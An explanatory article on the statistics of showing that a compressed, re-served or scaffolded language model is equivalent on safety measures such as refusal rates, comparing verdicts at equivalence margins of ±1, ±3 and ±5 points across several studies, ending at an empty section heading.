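# Equivalence margins in safety evaluations: how ±1, ±3 or ±5 percentage points changes the verdict on a model change

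## What does it mean to say that a changed model is equivalent on safety?

Equivalence testing is a family of statistical methods for showing that two things differ by less than a stated amount. It comes from drug regulation, where the maker of a generic medicine has to show that the product reaches the bloodstream much as the original does. Developers of large language models now face a similar task when they alter a model they have already tested for safety and released. They might compress it to run on cheaper hardware, move it to different serving software, or update it. Any such alteration to a deployed model is a model change, and the developer would like to show that the new version is as safe as the old one.

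A common safety measure is the refusal rate, the share of test prompts that a model declines to answer. Evaluators measure it separately for harmful prompts, where a high rate is good, and for harmless ones, where a high rate makes the model less useful. Calling a changed model equivalent on this measure means only that its refusal rate on a certain kind of prompt differs from the old model's by less than a margin the developer fixed in advance. Both the difference and the margin are in percentage points, or points for short, so a move from 95% to 94% is a fall of one point.

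Developers have one practical reason, from regulation, to claim that a changed model is equivalent on safety. Under the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories do not have to publish a description of their risk assessment results for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer".

### The same prompts, before and after

To compare two versions of a model, an evaluator gives both the same prompts and marks each answer as a refusal or not, by hand, by checking for phrases typical of refusals, or by using another model as judge. Suppose the old model refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful prompts and the new one refuses 940. Because both models answered the same prompts, the evaluator can group the prompts by which models refused them, as well as comparing the totals.

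| | New model refuses | New model complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model refuses | 920 | 30 | 950 |
| Old model complies | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

Data of this kind are paired, and a prompt on which the two models behave differently is called a discordant pair. Here, 30 prompts went from refusal to compliance and 20 went the other way, which makes 50 discordant pairs and a discordance rate of 5.0%. The net change in the refusal rate is only −1.0 point because movements in opposite directions cancel.

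The 1,000 prompts are a sample of the harmful prompts users might send, and another sample would have given a somewhat different net change. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. For paired data it is the square root of (d − c²)/n, where d is the discordance rate, c the net change and n the number of prompts. With d = 0.05, c = −0.01 and n = 1,000, it is about 0.71 points. The discordance rate dominates the formula because the 950 prompts on which the models agree add nothing to the difference. Treating the two runs as separate samples would give a standard error of 1.02 points from the same answers.

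### Why "no significant difference" does not show sameness

The usual next step is to test for a difference, and the standard choice for paired yes-or-no data is McNemar's test. It uses only the discordant pairs, which here are the 50 prompts whose result changed. If each of these prompts had been equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 would occur about one time in five. This is above the conventional 5% threshold, so the result is not statistically significant, and the developer may feel entitled to report that the change had no effect on refusals.

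That conclusion does not follow. Suppose the developer had used only 100 prompts, and refusals had dropped from 95 to 90, with seven prompts moving to compliance and two to refusal. The change is again not significant by McNemar's test (chance alone would give a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time), yet the data are compatible with a fall of almost 11 points. With few enough prompts, no realistic change would reach significance, so a developer could get a nonsignificant result just by running a smaller test.

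Researchers in medicine and psychology have long mistaken a non-significant result for evidence of no difference. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, described a trial of two treatments for variceal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients, although the investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based the claim only on a non-significant result.

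In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited published claims that a compressed model matches its original, most of which relied on a small difference in benchmark accuracy. None of the 16 claims that met the audit's entry rule came with a numerical margin fixed in advance. Without a margin, "equivalent" could mean within half a percentage point or within ten, so there is nothing definite to test. Singh does not call any of the claims false, but objects that readers cannot check them against a standard set by the people who made them.

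### Two one-sided tests

The standard remedy is a procedure called two one-sided tests, or TOST. It turns the burden of proof around: the starting assumption is that the change did matter, and the data have to overturn it. The developer first fixes an equivalence margin m, the largest difference in either direction that will count as too small to matter. (How to justify a particular number is a separate and harder problem.) The assumption that the change mattered then splits into two null hypotheses, the statements that the data must refute:

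- the true refusal rate has fallen by m points or more;
- the true refusal rate has risen by m points or more.

The evaluator tests each of them separately at the 5% level. Only if the data reject both may the developer declare equivalence within ±m.

In the invented example, the observed change of −1.0 is 2.0 points, or about 2.8 standard errors, above the lower bound of a ±3-point margin. If the true fall were 3 points, a result at least that favourable would occur roughly 0.2% of the time, so the first test rejects a fall of 3 points or more. The upper bound of +3 is 4.0 points away, over five standard errors, so the second test rejects a rise of 3 points or more. Because both tests reject, the new model passes at ±3, and it passes more easily at ±5.

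The changed model fails the equivalence test at a margin of ±1 percentage point. The observed change is a fall of exactly one point, which is the lower bound. If the true fall were one point, half of all samples would look at least this good, so the test can't reject a fall of one point or more. It does reject a rise of one point or more, but equivalence requires rejecting both.

Even with two tests, the probability of declaring equivalence when the true difference is as large as the margin stays at or below 5%, apart from small approximation errors in the calculation. The true change cannot be both below −m and above +m, so only one null hypothesis can be true, and a false declaration of equivalence requires wrongly rejecting that one.

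The evaluator can get the same answer more quickly by computing a 90% confidence interval for the change and checking whether it lies wholly inside the margin. Here the interval is −1.0 plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, or about −2.2 to +0.2. It lies inside ±3 and ±5 but not ±1. The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because each of the two tests uses a 5% significance level, which leaves 5% outside the interval at each end.

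Real refusal data can look much like the invented case. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested eight small models on 520 harmful requests before and after compression. For one of them, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the strongest compression changed the outcome on 5.2% of the prompts and raised the refusal rate by a net 1.0 percentage point. That works out to about 16 new refusals and 11 new compliances, with a 90% interval for the net change of roughly −0.7 to +2.6 points. The paper tested for differences and set no equivalence margin, but on these figures the model would pass at ±3 and fail at ±1, as in the invented case. The interval is wider than in that case because there were about half as many prompts.

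TOST became established in statistics largely through Donald Schuirmann of the US Food and Drug Administration. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) credits the confidence-interval form to an earlier statistician, Westlake, and compares TOST with the method drug companies used at the time. The companies tested for a difference and, if they found none, checked that the test had an estimated power of at least 80%. Power is the probability that a test succeeds when the true difference has a stated size. Here, success meant detecting a difference large enough to matter. This method seems like a reasonable fix for the problem with small tests, and a model developer could easily reinvent it.

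Schuirmann showed that the older method can perversely pass an imprecise study and fail a far more precise one with the same observed difference. In one of the paper's cases, the margin is 20 units, the study is small and the observed difference is 10. With a standard error of 6, the older method declares the drugs equivalent. With a standard error of 2, it does not, because the difference is now statistically significant. TOST reverses both verdicts. The older method also did not reliably limit the probability of falsely declaring equivalence, which could reach about 12% in a study with 100 degrees of freedom (roughly, a hundred independent pieces of information about the variability) and approached 20% in larger ones.

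Drug regulators still use the interval rule. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, cite the criterion for generic medicines, which requires the 90% interval for the ratio of the new drug's average to the reference drug's to fall between 0.80 and 1.25. Lakens brought the method to psychologists with a spreadsheet and free software, and nine years later Tomek and colleagues are still urging life scientists to use it. Language-model researchers have also begun to use it. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) applied it to every pairing of eight models, with a margin of 5 points on a measure of fidelity. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* argues more generally that claiming two measurement conditions agree requires an equivalence test with a margin fixed in advance.

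### When only one direction matters

If a developer cares only that the new model is no less safe, the suitable procedure is a non-inferiority test, which drops one of the two null hypotheses. Glimm, Yau and Woehling (2019), in *Blinded sample size re-estimation in equivalence testing*, describe TOST as two non-inferiority tests, one in each direction. For harmful prompts, the evaluator tests only whether the data reject a fall of m points or more, so only the lower end of the interval matters. In the example that end is −2.2, so the new model passes at 3 points and fails at 1, as it did under TOST.

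The two procedures can give different verdicts when refusals rise. If 45 prompts had moved to refusal and 5 to compliance, the net change would be +4.0 points, with a 90% interval of about +2.9 to +5.1. The new model would pass a one-sided non-inferiority test at any margin but fail TOST at ±3. Which verdict is useful depends on the claim. The one-sided test suits the claim that the model has not become more willing to help with harm, and for that claim the rise is welcome. But a four-point rise counts against the claim that the model behaves as before, and it may be a warning that the model now refuses harmless requests too. The test on harmful prompts cannot show whether it does, so a developer who relies on that test also needs a one-sided test on harmless prompts to check for a rise in refusals.

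### Three verdicts, and how they differ from significance

Failing an equivalence test does not show that the change was harmful. Schuirmann stated that when the data do not reject the null hypothesis, one can conclude only that nobody has yet shown equivalence, and that a further study might. There are three possible verdicts. The models are equivalent if the 90% interval lies wholly inside the margin, and they differ by more than the margin if it lies wholly outside. If the interval crosses either bound, the result is inconclusive.

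The invented example is inconclusive at ±1 because its interval, −2.2 to +0.2, is consistent with both a true fall of two points and no fall. A test with this many prompts and this much discordance could not have passed at ±1. Even if the 50 changed prompts had split evenly, the interval would have run from about −1.2 to +1.2. Schuirmann writes of this situation, "There is such a thing as an inadequate study". A verdict of real difference requires much more lopsided counts. If 60 prompts had moved to compliance and 10 to refusal, the net change would be −5.0 points, with an interval of about −6.4 to −3.6, which lies entirely below the lower bound of a 3-point margin.

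These verdicts don't depend on statistical significance, which concerns whether the change differs from zero rather than whether it stays within the margin. If the invented example had 10,000 prompts and the same proportions, 300 would move to compliance and 200 to refusal. The net change would still be −1.0 point, but the 90% interval would narrow to about −1.4 to −0.6. The fall would be statistically significant because the interval excludes zero, and equivalent at ±3 because the whole interval lies within that margin. The model would refuse slightly less often than before, but the difference would be smaller than the developer had said would matter. Whether that is reassuring depends on whether 3 points was a sensible margin.

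A model can show a statistically significant difference and still pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026) compared the accuracy of 12 language models on Korean and English versions of the same kinds of puzzle, with a margin of 10 points. On matched puzzles, McNemar tests found a significant difference between the languages for four of the models. The gaps were no larger than 4.8 points, and all 12 models passed the equivalence test. By contrast, *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* compared sampling settings on 198 questions and obtained an interval that excluded zero but was too wide to establish equivalence.

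*Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) provides an example of the three-way rule. It studied activation steering, which shifts a model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector to its internal state as it runs. Steering tends to make a model less accurate on other tasks, and the study used school mathematics problems to test whether this loss is larger in a compressed model than in the original. Bhandari and Wade had planned to steer refusal as well but dropped it, so their results don't cover safety. The same decision rule would still apply to safety results.

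They fixed the rule before collecting data: a margin of 3 points, a 90% interval and three labels. A comparison is Equivalent if the interval lies within ±3, Meaningfully Worse if it lies entirely above +3 (the compressed model pays more for steering), and Inconclusive in every other case. These are four of their comparisons, for compression to 8 and to 4 bits per weight:

| Comparison with the uncompressed model | Difference in steering cost, points | 90% interval | Label |
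|---|---|---|---|
| Three models pooled, 8-bit | −1.0 | −2.6 to +0.7 | Equivalent |
| Three models pooled, 4-bit | −1.7 | −6.7 to +3.3 | Inconclusive |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | +1.4 | −1.6 to +4.3 | Inconclusive |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | −8.0 | −13.5 to −2.4 | Inconclusive |

All six single-model comparisons were inconclusive. This was expected, because the study's power analysis had shown that testing one model at a time had almost no chance of passing. Only pooling three models gave a narrow enough interval, and the study treats that result as descriptive because the full planned set of comparisons was not complete.

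The interval in the Mistral row excludes zero, so an ordinary test at the matching significance level would detect a difference. The interval also crosses the bound at −3, so it doesn't settle whether the difference exceeds the margin. The rule would have labeled even an interval entirely below −3 Inconclusive, because it has no label for a compressed model that does meaningfully better. That is tolerable when the only concern is that the compressed model might do worse. A developer applying the rule to refusal rates would first have to decide which direction counts as worse, and would probably want a fourth label for a large change in the other direction.

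Another explanation for the apparent improvement is that the compressed model had less accuracy to lose. Bhandari and Wade point out that compression to 4 bits had cut Mistral's accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5% before any steering.

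## How much does the verdict change between ±1, ±3 and ±5 points?

Widening the equivalence margin from ±1 to ±5 points reverses most of the verdicts in some studies and none in others. In the clearest published case, which concerns a setting in the software that serves a model, 2 of 22 comparisons passed at ±1, 9 at ±3 and 17 at ±5. In another report from the same project, all 14 comparisons passed at all three margins. The evidence comes from a handful of studies, some of which measured things other than refusals, and it doesn't show how often changing the margin changes the verdict.

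### A smaller attention cache

As a language model writes an answer, it keeps intermediate results for all the earlier text in an attention cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache takes up a lot of memory. vLLM, a program for serving models, can store the cache in 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halves the memory it needs and lets the same hardware serve more users at once. The model's weights stay the same, so an operator could easily assume that its safety does too.

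*Technical Report 145* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested that assumption on three small models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The last number in each name is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters. The report was published in May 2026 as part of Banterhearts, a series of self-published safety evaluations. Each model answered the same 1,003 prompts with a 16-bit and an 8-bit cache. The models always chose the most probable next word, so random sampling could not cause a difference.

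Of the 1,003 prompts, 518 tested safety and 485 tested capability with multiple-choice questions. Only 270 of the safety prompts tested refusal, using harmful requests or jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into complying). The rest tested social bias and truthfulness. Simple text-matching rules scored the refusals. When a language model rescored the safety answers as a check, its scores matched the automatic ones only 75% of the time, so some of the apparent changes may be scoring errors.

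Kadadekar also repeated parts of the experiment under other conditions. In all, there were 22 comparisons between the two cache settings:

- six on the full set of prompts, with one for safety and one for capability in each of the three models;
- eight on 250 safety prompts, with the two Llama models reading four different lengths of harmless text first;
- six on the 518 safety prompts, with the two Llama models handling one, four or eight requests at a time;
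- two on 100 five-turn conversations that ended in a safety test, one for each Llama model.

Of the 22 comparisons, 19 measured safety and 3 measured capability. They are not all independent, because the runs with one request at a time repeat the conditions of the main safety comparisons.

Kadadekar fixed the ±3 margin in advance and counted the passes at ±1 and ±5 to check how much that choice mattered. The share passing was 9% at ±1, 41% at ±3 and 77% at ±5. Loosening the margin from ±1 to ±5 changed 15 of the 22 verdicts on the same set of answers.

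The report gives individual test results for only five of the 22 comparisons and leaves the full list to a separate data file. It does contain enough other figures to work out approximate 90% intervals for all six comparisons on the full set of prompts:

| Comparison | Net change, points | 90% interval | ±1 | ±3 | ±5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, safety | −0.4 | −2.2 to +1.4 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
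| Llama-3.2-3B, safety | −0.6 | −2.4 to +1.2 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, safety | −3.1 | −5.9 to −0.3 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Llama-3.2-1B, capability | −0.2 | −1.9 to +1.5 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Llama-3.2-3B, capability | −1.6 | −3.2 to −0.1 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, capability | −6.8 | −10.3 to −3.3 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Like the invented example in the previous section, the two Llama safety results are inconclusive at ±1 and equivalent at ±3. Kadadekar recommends ±3 for ordinary chat products and ±1 for safety-critical ones. By that standard, none of the three models has yet qualified for safety-critical use with the smaller cache.

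Qwen's capability result is the only one of the six that shows a difference larger than 3 points, because its whole interval lies below −3. At ±5 even this result becomes inconclusive, since the interval crosses −5. A wider margin makes equivalence easier to show, but it also makes it harder to show a meaningful difference.

### Why Qwen did not narrowly miss

Qwen2.5-1.5B fails the safety test at both ±3 and ±5 points. The test requires the whole interval to lie inside the margin, and the interval runs from −5.91 to −0.27, so its lower end is 2.91 points beyond −3. Kadadekar writes that the model failed at ±3 by 0.09 points, but that figure compares the margin with the estimate of −3.09 instead of the interval.

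A slightly wider margin or a few hundred more prompts would probably not produce a pass, even though the model was described as missing by 0.09 points. With an interval this wide, the model could have passed at ±3 only if the observed change had been smaller than about 0.2 points in either direction. More prompts would narrow the interval, but no number would produce a pass at ±3 if the estimate stayed at −3.09. Kadadekar also describes the upper end of the interval as just above zero, but it is −0.27, which is below zero.

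According to the report's counts, 45 of Qwen's answers went from safe to unsafe and 35 went the other way, a net change of −1.9 points rather than −3.1. The report does not explain the discrepancy. With a change of −1.9, the interval would run from about −4.8 to +0.9. The model would then pass at ±5, but it does not pass at ±5 if −3.1 is right. It does not pass at ±3 with either figure.

### How solid are the counts of 2, 9 and 17?

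A wider margin can only add passes, so the direction of the trend is certain. The exact counts are less secure.

One of the two passes at ±1 is almost certainly the conversation test on Llama-3.2-3B. All 100 conversations ended with the same safety result under both cache settings, so the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and a zero-width interval, which fits inside any margin. This overstates the evidence. If the smaller cache made 2% of such conversations unsafe, a sample of 100 would still show no change about 13% of the time, and an equivalence test is supposed to keep that risk to 5%. With a method designed for small counts, this result would narrowly pass at ±3 and fail at ±1.

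Five comparisons failed at ±5, and figures elsewhere in the report indicate which ones. Two are Qwen's safety and capability results. A third is the conversation test on Llama-3.2-1B, where five conversations became unsafe and one became safe, giving an interval of about −8 to 0. The other two are almost certainly Llama-3.2-3B at two of the four text lengths, where the safety score moved by −3.4 and +4.8 points.

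If that is right, eight comparisons changed from fail to pass between ±3 and ±5, and five of them came from the group that varied the number of simultaneous requests. Those five failures at ±3 are hard to explain, because all the net changes in that group were smaller than one point. Each comparison also used the same 518 prompts as the main safety comparisons, where the Llama models passed at ±3 with changes of similar size. Kadadekar attributes the failures to the limited number of prompts, but the main comparisons used no more prompts. A different calculation may be responsible. If these five had also passed at ±3, the count there would have been 14 of 22 instead of 9, and most of the changes in verdict would have come between ±1 and ±3.

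### When every margin gives the same answer

For another serving change, a change in batch size, the verdict was the same at all three margins. Servers often process several users' requests together in a batch. The batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round as they go, the totals differ very slightly. Occasionally this changes a word, and with it the rest of the answer.

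Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 141* (2026) tested seven models, with 1.2 to 3.8 billion parameters, in its core experiment, giving each about 950 prompts at batch sizes from 1 to 32. A smaller follow-up used a stricter form of batching, sending the server a whole list of prompts in one call. For the equivalence tests, the lab pooled the seven models and compared a batch size of 1 with each larger size, which gave seven comparisons for safety and seven for capability.

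The lab tested only the ±3 margin, and all 14 comparisons passed. They would also pass at ±1 and ±5, because none of the published 95% intervals extends more than 0.71 points from zero, and the 90% intervals used in an equivalence test are narrower. The margin would have to fall to about 0.65 points before any comparison failed. Four of the 95% intervals exclude zero, so the data are precise enough to detect changes of a few tenths of a point and to show that these changes are smaller than any of the three margins.

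The batch-size tests differed from the cache tests in two ways that make the interval narrower, as the next section explains. They used more answers, roughly 3,300 for each batch size in the main experiment against at most 518 for each cache setting. Changing the batch size also altered far fewer answers. The discordance rate for safety was 0.6% in the core experiment, while the smaller cache changed between 6% and 15% of the safety results on the full set of prompts.

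The batch-size results are an average over seven models, which can hide a larger change in one of them. The low discordance rate is somewhat reassuring. A single model with 468 safety prompts and a discordance rate of 1% would have an interval of about 0.8 points on either side of its net change. It could pass at ±1 only if the net change was very close to zero.

### Larger models inside scaffolds

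Both Banterhearts reports tested small models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026; latest version October 2026) tested six much larger ones, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A scaffold is a program wrapped around a model, for example to let it work in several steps or check its own answers. Adding one doesn't change the model itself, but evaluators still need to check, as they do after compression, whether measured safety has stayed within the margin.

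Gringras compared direct use of each model with three scaffolds. ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, which the first copy may then revise. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, has the model answer each one separately and combines the answers.

The study scored 60,112 answers on four benchmarks, which covered social bias (BBQ), truthfulness (TruthfulQA), sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with the user) and refusal (XSTest and OR-Bench). The refusal benchmark combines 125 prompts that the model should refuse and 375 that it should answer into a single score, so a fall in that score could mean more harmful answers or more needless refusals.

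Gringras registered a margin of ±2 points before collecting the data and named 1, 3 and 5 points as alternatives. With all the benchmarks pooled, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the safety score by 0.8 points (90% intervals −1.2 to −0.3 and −1.4 to −0.3). Both pass the equivalence test at ±2, ±3 and ±5 but fail at ±1, so the finding that they are equivalent to direct use depends on Gringras having registered 2 points rather than 1. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points and fails at all four margins.

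The results for individual benchmarks vary much more. Gringras reports that 4 of the 12 comparisons were equivalent at ±2. The verdicts at the other margins follow from the published intervals:

| Benchmark | Scaffold | Net change, points | 90% interval | Smallest margin passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | ReAct | −0.2 | −0.72 to +0.31 | ±1 |
| Bias | Multi-agent | −7.6 | −8.58 to −6.48 | None |
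| Bias | Map-reduce | −8.3 | −9.16 to −7.52 | None |
| Sycophancy | ReAct | +0.3 | −1.13 to +1.70 | ±2 |
| Sycophancy | Multi-agent | +2.1 | +0.85 to +3.31 | ±5 |
| Sycophancy | Map-reduce | +0.2 | −1.54 to +2.07 | ±3 |
| Truthfulness | ReAct | +0.6 | −0.06 to +1.29 | ±2 |
| Truthfulness | Multi-agent | +4.1 | +3.20 to +5.12 | None |
| Truthfulness | Map-reduce | −19.4 | −20.54 to −18.14 | None |
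| Refusal | ReAct | −5.2 | −6.39 to −4.13 | None |
| Refusal | Multi-agent | −0.5 | −1.24 to +0.28 | ±2 |
| Refusal | Map-reduce | +6.7 | +5.04 to +8.35 | None |

One comparison passes at ±1, four at ±2, five at ±3 and six at ±5. The pass rate at ±3 is almost the same as in the cache study (42% against 41%), but the reasons for failure differ. Six of the seven comparisons that fail at ±3 have intervals wholly outside the margin, so the scaffold changed the score by more than 3 points. The seventh, the multi-agent result on sycophancy, is inconclusive. In the cache study, the available figures suggest that nearly all the failures at ±3 were inconclusive, and many of those comparisons passed at a looser margin. Loosening the margin has little effect on the scaffold results because most of the remaining failures reflect large changes.

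Some of the scaffold results miss a margin by very little. The map-reduce result on sycophancy misses ±2 by 0.07 points. Gringras computed the intervals by randomly resampling the test questions 2,000 times, and a different set of samples could shift the end of an interval by that much. The multi-agent result on truthfulness misses ±5 by 0.12 points, but it is an improvement, so a non-inferiority test would have passed it at any margin.

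On the refusal benchmark, the multi-agent scaffold passes at ±2 points, ReAct lowers the score by about 5 points and fails at all four margins, and map-reduce fails because it raises the score by nearly 7. Map-reduce's large losses on the bias and truthfulness benchmarks may owe a good deal to their multiple-choice format. Gringras found that splitting up a question usually removed the answer options from its parts. An equivalence test still correctly shows that the score has changed, but it doesn't show whether the model has become less safe or the test has become harder to take.

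### A comparison between companies' models

*Response drift across frontier large language models* also used several margins, but it compared different companies' models rather than two versions of the same model, and it did not measure refusals. Forty-seven people rated how closely answers to 62 questions matched a reference answer written by experts. Eight of the ten models had average scores within 2.9 points of each other, and the paper tested all 28 pairs of those eight. Every pair passed at the main margin of ±5, and 24 passed at ±3. The paper also named ±7 as a lenient alternative, which could not change any verdict because every pair had already passed at ±5.

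The reported number of pairs that passed at ±3 is doubtful if the authors ran Welch's t-test, as they say they did. That test treats the two models' scores as separate samples, even though both models answered the same questions. The 95% interval for each model's average extends about 3 points either side, which is too wide for any pair to pass Welch's test at ±3, even two models with identical averages. A paired test could have produced the reported counts, because the eight models tended to score well and badly on the same questions.

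### Changes too large for the margin to matter

If the observed change is larger than the margin, the model cannot pass, however many prompts the evaluator uses. Some kinds of compression cause changes well above 5 points, so the model fails at all three margins.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) provides the clearest examples. Kadadekar, who also wrote the cache study, examined six models after quantization, a form of compression that stores a model's weights in fewer bits. In seven of the 11 versions compressed with the 4-bit methods AWQ or GPTQ, refusals fell by 12 to 68 points, while a standard measure of text quality fell by less than two points or improved. The largest loss was in Llama-3.2-1B, which passed at ±3 on safety with the smaller cache. Kadadekar did not run formal equivalence tests but notes that these losses are far outside any plausible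 margin.

Compression to 4 bits does not always have this effect. With another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, the refusal rate as scored by a judge model changed by at most 2.7 points in any of the six models. A 2.7-point change cannot pass at ±1. It could pass at ±3 only if the interval extended less than 0.3 points beyond the estimate, and at ±5 with a moderate number of prompts.

### The shares side by side

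The table below gives the share of comparisons that pass at each margin. It leaves out the 4-bit losses, which fail at all three margins. The shares for the batch-size and scaffold studies partly come from applying the margins to published intervals. Averaging the rows would be misleading, because the studies differ in what they measured, how large the real changes were and how many answers they collected.

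| Study and change | Sample size per comparison | Pass at ±1 | Pass at ±3 | Pass at ±5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar, 8-bit attention cache | 100 to 518 prompts or conversations | 2 of 22 (9%) | 9 of 22 (41%) | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| Banterhearts Research Lab, batch size | About 1,400 to 3,400 answers per batch size, seven models pooled | 14 of 14 (100%) | 14 of 14 (100%) | 14 of 14 (100%) |
| Gringras, scaffolds by benchmark | About 2,500 to 4,900 answers per setup, five or six models pooled | 1 of 12 (8%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
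| Gringras, scaffolds with benchmarks pooled | About 15,000 answers per setup | 0 of 3 (0%) | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| *Response drift across frontier large language models*, pairs of different models | 62 questions, 47 raters | Not reported | 24 of 28 (86%) | 28 of 28 (100%) |

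## Why can the same data pass at one margin and fail at another?

A set of results passes an equivalence test at any margin above a certain minimum and fails at any margin below it. For many of the comparisons in the previous section, this minimum was between 1 and 5 points, so their verdicts changed with the margin. The minimum depends on the observed net change, the number of prompts, and the share of prompts on which the two models behave differently.

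### The smallest margin that passes

A result passes when its 90% interval, the net change plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, lies wholly inside the margin m. The end of the interval farther from zero therefore decides the verdict. If the net change is c and the standard error s, this gives:

smallest passing margin = |c| + 1.645 × s

When the change is only a few points, the paired standard error is close to √(d/n), where d is the discordance rate and n is the number of prompts. This equals (√D)/n, where D is the number of discordant pairs, so readers can often calculate it from published counts.

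*KV-Cache Quantization x Safety* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports those counts. When Llama-3.2-1B switched to the 8-bit attention cache, 33 of its 518 safety results changed, a discordance rate of 6.4%. The square root of 33 is 5.74, and dividing by 518 gives a standard error of 1.1 points. Multiplying that by 1.645 gives 1.8 points. Even if the 33 changes had cancelled exactly, the model could not have passed at any margin below about ±1.8, which is the floor of the comparison. The observed change of −0.4 points raises the smallest passing margin to ±2.2, so the model failed at ±1 and passed at ±3.

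The same calculation for all six comparisons on the full set of prompts gives these values, in points:

| Comparison | Discordant pairs | Floor | Net change | Smallest passing margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, safety | 33 of 518 | 1.8 | −0.4 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, safety | 32 of 518 | 1.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, safety | 80 of 518 | 2.8 | −3.1 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, capability | 25 of 485 | 1.7 | −0.2 | 1.9 |
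| Llama-3.2-3B, capability | 20 of 485 | 1.5 | −1.65 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, capability | 107 of 485 | 3.5 | −6.8 | 10.3 |

All six floors are above 1 point, so at these discordance rates every comparison would fail at ±1 whatever the direction of the changes. The failures at ±1 are therefore not evidence that the smaller cache affects safety. The Llama-3.2-3B capability comparison has the lowest floor of the six, but it fails at ±3 because of its net change.

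Using only part of the data raises the floor. Of the 518 safety prompts, 270 tested refusal, and 16 of those changed result in each Llama model. That rate of change is close to the rate on the full set, but with about half as many prompts, the floor rises to 2.4 points. According to the counts, refusals rose by 1.5 points in Llama-3.2-1B and fell by 1.5 points in Llama-3.2-3B, so the smallest passing margin is 3.9 for both. Neither model would pass at ±3 on refusals alone, although both passed on safety as a whole. Based on the study's average scores, the fall for Llama-3.2-3B is only 0.7 points, but its smallest passing margin would still be about 3.2.

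*MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of language models as mathematics tutors, compared six conditions with 530 dialogues in each. One pair of conditions differed by 0.6 points, with a 90% interval of −3.6 to +4.7, and another by 2.1 points, with an interval of −2.0 to +6.2. The intervals are almost equally wide, but only the first pair passes at ±5. With a floor of a little over 4 points (half the interval's width), a pair could pass at ±5 only if its observed difference was below about 0.9 points. Three of the 15 pairs passed at ±5, and all 15 passed at ±10.

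### How many prompts does a margin need?

An evaluator can calculate the smallest passing margin only after running a test. To plan the test, the evaluator needs to know how many prompts will give a harmless model change a good chance of passing. The usual target is an 80% chance, known as 80% power.

Suppose the true difference is zero. The observed change will still vary around zero by chance, and the model passes only if this change stays within m − 1.645s in either direction. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* sets out the reason: the procedure declares equivalence only when both tests reject. For 80% power, the observed change may stray too far in 20% of samples, which means 10% on each side. In a normal distribution, 10% of outcomes lie more than 1.282 standard errors above the centre and 10% lie as far below it. The margin therefore has to equal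 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.926 standard errors. Squaring this and substituting √(d/n) for the standard error gives:

prompts needed = 8.56 × d / m²

Here d and m are proportions, so 6.4% is 0.064 and one point is 0.01. At Llama-3.2-1B's discordance rate, the test needs about 5,500 prompts for a margin of ±1 point, 610 for ±3 and 220 for ±5. Because the formula divides by the square of the margin, a margin one third as wide needs nine times as many prompts.

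With the 518 prompts that Kadadekar used, a cache that had no effect on Llama-3.2-1B's overall safety score would have had no chance of passing at ±1, a 71% chance at ±3 and a chance of over 99% at ±5. At Qwen2.5-1.5B's discordance rate of 15.4%, those chances are zero, 7% and 79%. Qwen would probably have failed at ±3 even if the cache had no net effect, so we can infer little about the cache from that failure. The observed fall of 3.1 points is still a reason to test the model again with more prompts.

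A true change of zero is also the most favourable case. If the new model really is slightly different, the observed change will tend to lie closer to one of the bounds, and the interval has to be narrower to fit. The table shows the number of prompts needed for 80% power at a discordance rate of 6.4%:

| True change in either direction | ±1 | ±3 | ±5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5,500 | 610 | 220 |
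| 0.5 points | 15,700 | 680 | 230 |
| 1 point | Not possible | 980 | 260 |
| 2 points | Not possible | 3,900 | 430 |

Entries are marked "not possible" where the true change equals or exceeds the margin. The test is supposed to fail in those cases, and more prompts do not help. When the true change is just inside the margin, 80% power is possible but may require an impractical number of prompts. If the cache's true effect on Llama-3.2-1B is the observed fall of 0.4 points, showing equivalence at ±1 would take about 10,900 prompts, twice as many as for a true change of zero.

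### Planning without knowing the discordance rate

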